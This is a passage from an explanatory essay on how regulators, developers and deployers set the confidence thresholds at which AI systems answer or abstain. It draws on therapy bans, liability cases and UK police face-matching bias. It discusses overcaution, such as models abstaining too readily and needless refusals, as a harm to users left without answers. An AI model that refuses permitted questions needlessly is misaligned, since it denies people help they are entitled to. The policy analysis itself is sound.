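Regulators elsewhere could also usefully pair a limit on wrong answers with one on unnecessary refusals to answer, because the first limit alone would favour a system that hardly ever answers. But it must be possible to meet both limits at once. Suppose a regulator required that at most 5% of answers be wrong and that a system answer at least 60% of questions. At a threshold of 0.9, the system in the earlier table gets 3% of its answers wrong but answers only 40% of the questions. At 0.75, it answers 70% but gets about 8% of its answers wrong. A regulator who set those limits without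 testing them would unintentionally ban the system.

### Banning answers in a whole field

Some legislatures forbid certain answers no matter how confident the system is. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or communicate with clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025 proposed letting people sue a chatbot's owner if it gave substantive advice that an unlicensed person could not legally give.

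A ban has the same effect as a threshold above 1. If declining to answer carries no penalty, this is the right threshold when a system's confidence can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones and its overall accuracy is too low to offset the penalty for errors. If the system in the earlier table gave every answer the same confidence, then with an error penalty of 9 it could answer all 1,000 questions and score −920, or answer none and score 0, so a ban would be better. If its confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones, it could answer 400 questions and score 280, which a ban would prevent.

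The experiments on stated thresholds partly support bans when a deployer relies on the prompt alone to set the threshold, because at high thresholds even leading models did worse than if they had never answered. The case for a ban is weaker when the deployer has a tested external threshold.

Accuracy may not be the main reason for the Illinois law, though. A therapist has to notice when a client is in danger, and a licensing board can discipline a therapist who does harm. A legislature could reasonably require both safeguards even if an AI system gave the right advice 99% of the time.

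A ban harms people who can't find or afford a professional. How much it harms them depends on what the law covers. Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, which keeps useful information available but may tempt companies to offer much the same conversations and call them self-help.

### Making companies pay for errors instead

Under liability law, the company sets the threshold and pays for some of the harm its wrong answers cause. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying his ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The tribunal rejected the airline's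 argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

The tribunal didn't need to know the chatbot's confidence or choose a threshold for it, which is a large practical advantage over the other kinds of rule. A company that expects to pay for its errors has a reason to estimate its own penalties, including for questions no regulator has thought about.

However, liability leads to the right threshold only under fairly strict conditions. Let b be the share of an answer's benefit that the company receives, and s the share of an error's harm that it pays for. If abstaining costs it nothing, its best threshold is

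t = sL/(b + sL)

This equals the user's own threshold, L/(1 + L), only if s equals b. If most injured users never sue, s is too small and the company sets its threshold too low, as in the earlier example of a developer. But liability can make a company too cautious. If L is 9, a company that receives a third of the benefit and pays for all the harm will choose about 0.96 instead of 0.9. Users can rarely sue over an answer that a system didn't give, so higher damages may correct careless companies while making careful ones withhold more answers.

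Small losses are the least likely to lead to a claim. Few people would spend months pursuing C$650, and a wrong answer that costs each of 100,000 customers C$5 might never reach a tribunal. Liability also comes after the harm, so it doesn't give people the advance notice that *Santosky* required. Companies can, however, eventually learn what to expect from repeated judgments.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes some liability claims easier. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it doesn't comply. A court can also presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to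 prevent that kind of harm. Public rules on accuracy could therefore support liability claims as well as serve as an alternative to them.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not a purely financial loss like Moffatt's. Its preamble also excludes information itself from the definition of a product. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a wrong dose from a chatbot is a defect in the software or merely incorrect information.

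### What regulators know about costs

To set a confidence threshold, a regulator needs to estimate the harm from wrong answers and from declining to answer. Companies see far more conversations than a government does, and deployers know details of their own setting, such as whether a pharmacist is on duty. But companies also lack much of the information because many people never report a wrong answer, and a regulator can require several companies to report serious errors in the same format. The regulator's disadvantage is greatest for small services with unusual users and smallest for common questions that many companies answer.

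Better data wouldn't settle every disagreement. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies signal detection theory, a method for choosing a cut-off when evidence is uncertain, to decisions about new technology. A regulator can mistakenly block a safe innovation or mistakenly allow a harmful one, and the best decision depends on the expected harm from each mistake. Kaivanto concedes that opposing interest groups dispute all of these harms. In the model, when the evidence is worse at separating harmful innovations from harmless ones, a smaller difference between the harms is enough to push the decision to an extreme. If people stop trusting the evidence altogether, some will want no restrictions and others will want a ban.

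A company that sees silence as a serious problem and a patients' group that fears errors can agree on most questions if they both trust the confidence scores, because both will want the system to answer when its confidence is 0.99 and stay silent when it is 0.1. If the scores aren't trustworthy, the company will want the system to answer everything, while the patients' group will want it to answer nothing. A regulator may therefore make more progress by first requiring independent tests of calibration than by trying to settle the error penalty.

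Tribe's warning that influential people may be sheltered from the errors they tolerate applies to regulators too. He compared the rules such people would choose with those they would choose if they didn't know their position in society. An official with a family doctor may set a high threshold for medical chatbots without noticing how much unanswered questions harm someone who has no doctor. For a system that detects benefit fraud, the same official may accept a threshold that is too low, since the system will never flag them.

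### Whether the rules age too quickly

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its accuracy rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply 40 months later. Developers will have replaced their models several times by then. This is a serious problem for a rule that names a technique or sets a minimum accuracy, because a demanding minimum can become easy to meet within a year.

A threshold based on harm needs updating less often because it doesn't depend on how good the model is. A stronger model answers more questions at the same threshold. The threshold has to change mainly when the consequences do. In the pharmacy example, it should rise if customers gain easy access to something more reliable than the pharmacist.

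The tests behind the number need updating more often than the number itself, since developers may train on old questions and users start asking new ones. China's standard fixes the 95% and 5% limits but has developers update the question banks at least once a month, and it requires a new assessment after important model updates. Bit Wise notes that the draft gave little guidance on which updates are important, so developers had some freedom to avoid retesting.

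### One number for a general-purpose model

Kaivanto argues that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots, are poorly suited to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of limited size and length. A sandbox helps a regulator learn the consequences of allowing or blocking a product while keeping any harm small. But people can use a foundation model for an open-ended range of purposes, including harmful ones that its developer never intended, so nobody can list all the consequences in advance.

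That argument is about whether to allow a technology, but the same difficulty affects a single answering threshold. Suppose a regulator applies one rule to everything a chatbot does, and the chatbot's confidence levels are distributed as in the earlier table. The scores below are for 1,000 trivia questions (L = 1), 1,000 drug questions from people who can easily ask a pharmacist (L = 9), and 1,000 drug questions from people with nobody to ask (L = 9, with a penalty of 5 for each abstention).

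| Rule | Trivia | Drugs, pharmacist available | Drugs, nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 616 | −920 | −920 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 646 | −370 | −870 |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 376 | 280 | −2,720 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | −5,000 |

A threshold of 0.9 is the best of these rules when a pharmacist is available. For trivia it scores 270 points less than a threshold of 0.5, and for people with nobody to ask it scores 1,850 less. No amount of research into average consequences would produce one threshold that was right for all three groups.

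This objection is decisive against a single legal threshold for a whole model, but it applies equally to a developer's single default. It is much weaker against a rule for a particular use. A regulator can estimate the harm from wrong answers about combining medicines on a pharmacy's website, where customers can reach a pharmacist, without listing every possible use of a foundation model. It could then set a minimum threshold of 0.9 for that service without changing the threshold on the hiker's phone.

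Such a rule would not protect a customer who asked a general chatbot the same question at home. Extending it to every chatbot would protect that customer, but it would also deny answers to people with nobody else to ask, unless the rule required the chatbot to find out first whether the person could get help elsewhere.

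## Sharing the decision and revising it after release

The parties can share the choice of threshold. A regulator sets a minimum for questions where a wrong answer would harm someone other than the user. The developer supplies confidence scores, with evidence of how often answers at each score are right. The deployer chooses a default for each type of question and explains it in writing. Users can then adjust the threshold within a range the deployer publishes.

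The other parts of the decision depend on the developer's part, because a threshold of 0.9 means little if nobody has checked the scores against actual accuracy. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a pilot test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to pick the right court holding from a list and state its confidence. When the list contained no correct holding, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 0.91. Abstaining below 0.90 reduced the mistakes, but finding a cut-off that works takes labelled data. A developer should therefore publish, for each model version and broad type of question, the share of answers that were right at each confidence score and the number of answers tested. The deployer would still need to recalibrate on its own users' questions.

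Experts have supported sharing decisions about risk thresholds for advanced AI, such as the level of danger at which a company must add safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, reports the views of 166 experts. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average was −1.43 for letting AI companies set thresholds alone and −0.42 for leaving them to governments alone. The survey did not cover when a chatbot should say "I don't know", but two of its findings seem to apply there too. The experts strongly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how companies and others set them (1.54).

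### A health assistant with three thresholds

Suppose a health service runs a public chatbot, with nurses on a phone line for questions it doesn't answer. The numbers below are only illustrative and apply to recalibrated confidence. L is the penalty for an error, and C is the penalty for abstaining.

| Type of question | Assumed costs | Public minimum | Deployer's default | User's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
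| General information, such as how long a cold lasts | L = 2, C = 0.5 | None | 0.5 | Any |
| The user's own medicines | L = 9, C = 0.5 | None | 0.85 | 0.7 to 0.95 |
| A dose for someone else, such as a child | L = 19, C = 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 to 0.99 |

At a confidence of 0.88, the chatbot answers questions about colds. It also answers questions about the user's own medicines, unless that user has chosen a stricter setting. If a parent asks about a child's dose, it passes the question to a nurse.

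The range for the user's own medicines allows for people for whom a wrong answer or no answer would do more or less harm than the deployer assumed. Someone who finds it hard to phone might have a C of 2, which gives a threshold of 0.7. Someone with kidney disease might have an L of 29, which gives 0.95. For a child's dose, the parent can only raise the threshold, because a wrong answer would harm the child rather than the parent.

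The deployer's written reasons could be short. For questions about a child's dose, the deployer might write that overdoses are dangerous in small children, that a nurse usually answers within five minutes, and that the service will review the threshold if waiting times double. A reader who disagrees could then dispute a particular assumption.

### When the parties disagree

A user might want an answer about their own medicines when the chatbot's confidence is only 0.6. On Jeffrey's view the user should decide, since the user will bear the loss and the deployer is imposing its own values. Someone more worried about wishful thinking would side with the deployer. With the scores in the table, accepting an answer at 0.7 loses an average of 1.5 points compared with phoning a nurse, and accepting one at 0.3 loses 5.5, so the lower limit prevents the worst mistakes.

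The deployer has the better case while the phone line is open. If the line is closed and the user can't reach anyone else, C might rise to 5 and the threshold would fall to 0.4. Both views then favour giving the answer with a clear warning. The range should therefore depend on whether help is available, like the tiers discussed earlier.

The deployer can also conflict with the regulator. Suppose a parent in a remote area has a feverish baby and no way to reach a nurse, and the chatbot's confidence in the dose is 0.8. If the harm from silence is 10, the threshold should be 0.45, but the public minimum is 0.9. Someone who considers only the harm to this family would let the deployer answer. *Santosky* supports the regulator, because people should know the standard in advance. A deployer that could waive the minimum whenever it thought silence was dangerous might also waive it to save money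 on nurses.

The regulator should prevail, but it should write the exception into the rule. The rule could lift the minimum when a user confirms that no professional is reachable, provided the deployer records each case. The parent then gets an answer without the deployer deciding when the rule applies.

A developer can undermine a deployer's choice of threshold by training the model to abstain too readily. If the developer does this because low confidence scores are unreliable, its decision should stand, since the deployer's knowledge of its users doesn't make the scores accurate. If it does so because it considers errors too serious, the deployer should decide, because the deployer knows what people are asking and who can help them.

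Users' caution can harm others too. Each person who raises the threshold to 0.99 sends more questions to the nurses, so other callers wait longer. This is a reason to let the deployer set an upper limit on the threshold as well as a lower one, at least while the phone line is short of staff.

### How British police moved a face-match threshold

British police, for example, have moved the threshold of a face-matching system they run, though most of the harm from its errors falls on others. The system can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns possible matches above the threshold.

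Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and police chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

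The reporters based this account on council documents. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published on 4 December 2025, acknowledges the uneven performance but doesn't mention the change of threshold. The underlying test, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), gives these rates:

| Face-match threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, everyone | False match, white people | False match, Black women |
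|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 71.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(A false match here means that a search for someone who isn't in the database returns at least one person.)

The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold police were using. But according to the Home Office's summary, the system found the right person over 99% of the time at the operational setting. In the laboratory's test, it reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, so police were probably using a threshold at which the groups differed widely.

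In the test, 0.85 looks like a good compromise, since it removed nearly all the false matches and lowered the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. Police might not get the same result, because the laboratory used mostly clear photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, while real searches often start with blurred CCTV footage. The police figures also count all possible matches, whether or not they were correct. The higher threshold did little harm if most of the lost leads were wrong, but it may have let many offenders escape if most were right. The forces' complaint would be much more persuasive if they had measured how many were right.

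#### Why a face match is not an answer

The probability that a match is correct depends on how many of the people police search for are in the database, so a similarity score can't be read as that probability. At a threshold of 0.8 and the laboratory's rates, if half of those people are in the database, about 97% of the searches that return anyone include the right person. If only one in 20 is, about 66% do. Scores from different software also aren't comparable, so a law that required 0.8 for every product would be stricter for some than for others. A better public minimum would limit the rate of false matches for each group.

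The software also produces leads for someone to check, whereas a chatbot's user may act on an answer at once. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigator must both review a match and look for other evidence. These checks can justify a lower threshold, as any reliable review can, but they don't always work. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know matches weren't evidence. They also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

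The council documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

#### Who saw the reasons

Some forces already have to justify a lower threshold. South Wales Police uses 0.64 for live face matching, with different software, and officers can lower it only "with a full rationale", according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. But the chiefs' council also had written reasons in 2024, when it acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold reduced bias and complained about the effect on police work.

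No outsider was in a position to object. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December, the deputy commissioner said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before. Police chiefs had learned of it more than a year earlier. A deployer should therefore send its reasons to the regulator before it lowers a threshold that protects other people, and the old threshold should stay in force until the regulator replies.

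In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government promises a new law and an independent body that can monitor police use of the technology and enforce standards. It is not yet clear whether that body will control face-match thresholds.

### When one threshold treats groups differently

Chatbots can treat groups unequally in a similar way. Suppose a health assistant's answers with a raw score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in English but only 70% of the time in Swahili. With a cut-off of 0.85 on the raw score, the system shows these answers in both languages, but the Swahili ones are wrong three times as often. If the deployer recalibrates each language separately, the Swahili answers get a confidence of 0.7 and the system withholds them, so Swahili speakers see fewer wrong answers but also fewer answers overall.

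Holding a model to the same error rate in every language can leave it declining most questions in some of them. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on professionally translated exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The models' confidence was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in the African languages, scoring 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English on a scale where 0.5 is chance. If each model answered only the African-language questions it was most confident about, it could answer an average of 7.6% of them without exceeding its error rate on the full set of English questions. Recalibration couldn't raise this figure because it didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence.

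The questions may be harder for the models in these languages. When Grimbly compared the African-language results with results on only the hardest English questions, chosen so that accuracy matched, the gap in confidence almost disappeared. A developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem, but Swahili speakers get few reliable answers either way. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, which may do better.

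Separate thresholds for each group don't necessarily solve the problem. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) tried them on software that detects abusive comments. For comments mentioning white people, the gap in error rates shrank by only 0.002, and for comments mentioning Muslims it grew by 0.019. The software made many of its mistakes with high confidence, so no threshold could remove them without also removing many correct decisions.

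Similarly, raising the threshold to 0.9 in the face-matching test equalised the rate of false matches across groups, at zero, but left a gap in missed matches. The software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

A deployer could lower the threshold for Swahili speakers until the system answered as many of their questions as it does for English speakers, but they would then get many more wrong answers. A lower threshold is justified only if getting no answer harms them more than it harms English speakers, perhaps because none of the nurses speaks Swahili. Hiring an interpreter for the phone line would help them more than changing the threshold.

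### What to record

A deployer can't tell whether a threshold still works without keeping records. For each type of question, it should record:

- the threshold, who chose it and when, and the values of L and C behind it
- coverage and error rate, overall and for each group, with the number of answers checked
- the share of withheld answers that would have been right
- complaints about silence as well as complaints about errors
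- the model version, the prompt and the date of the last calibration test

Combining all question types can hide serious problems. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) set a 10% error target for Laya, the badly calibrated model mentioned earlier. A single cut-off for all question types gave 6.9% coverage and a 13.0% error rate. A separate cut-off for each type gave 45.4% coverage and a 10.3% error rate, which is far more useful but still slightly above the target.

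A question's format, as well as its subject, can affect how often a system abstains. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found an abstention rate of 34.5% on true-or-false questions but at most 7.4% on multiple-choice questions under the same conditions. If users start asking more yes-or-no questions, coverage could fall even if the system's knowledge hasn't changed.

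Complaints can understate errors relative to needless abstentions because people notice a missing answer more easily than a wrong one. Suppose users complain about one in 10 needless abstentions but only one in 100 errors. If the deployer receives 20 complaints of each kind, there were about 200 needless abstentions and 2,000 errors. The deployer should therefore have experts check a random sample of answers, including some that the system withheld.

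Small groups take longer to check. If Swahili speakers ask 200 questions a month and the system answers 7.6% of them, collecting 100 answers takes more than six months. The deployer could instead pay Swahili speakers to write test questions, much as the police software test recruited volunteers. This would also avoid collecting personal information about real users.

The records should show whether the scores need recalibrating or the costs have changed. For example, if the nurses' phone line has closed, C has risen and the threshold should fall. The parties should agree in advance which results will trigger a review. Otherwise a deployer may review the threshold only when referrals become expensive, much as police forces objected when they got fewer leads.

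### After a model update

An update can make an old cut-off wrong even if the new model is more accurate. Suppose answers with a raw score of 0.85 were right 85% of the time with the old model but are right only 70% of the time with the new one. For a question about the user's own medicines, showing such an answer is now worth −2 on average, while silence is worth −0.5. The right threshold is still an 85% chance of being correct, because the values assigned to each outcome haven't changed, but reaching it may now take a raw score of 0.95.

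The cut-off can change a lot from one model to another. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six small models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The cut-off that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold between them. In the worst case, using another model's cut-off lowered a model's F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed opportunities, by 28 points on a 100-point scale.

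Even a new prompt can invalidate a cut-off. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a cut-off chosen to keep errors below 10% resulted in 20.3% errors after the prompt began asking for step-by-step reasoning. Resetting the cut-off with examples of the new prompt lowered errors to 6.7%, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions.

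Before releasing an update, the deployer should run the old and new versions on the same labelled questions and recalibrate the new one. Checking only the answers that look risky isn't enough, since *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single warning sign that reliably identified which answers would get worse. If coverage or errors change sharply for any group, the old version should stay in use until the deployer knows why.

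Many deployers use another language model to grade answers, and an update to that model can also alter the measured error rate, even when the chatbot itself hasn't changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared versions of three such judges. The share of verdicts that were reversed was 12, 35 and 14 percentage points higher after a version change than when the same version was run twice. The deployer should therefore keep a set of answers that people have graded and test each new judge on it.

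Refusing updates avoids this work but can preserve faults that the developer has already fixed. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the database was running version 5.5 when the laboratory tested the police software, while the current version was 5.9. The vendor said the later versions had significantly reduced the bias. Police might have recovered some of their lost leads by testing a newer version instead of returning to the old threshold.
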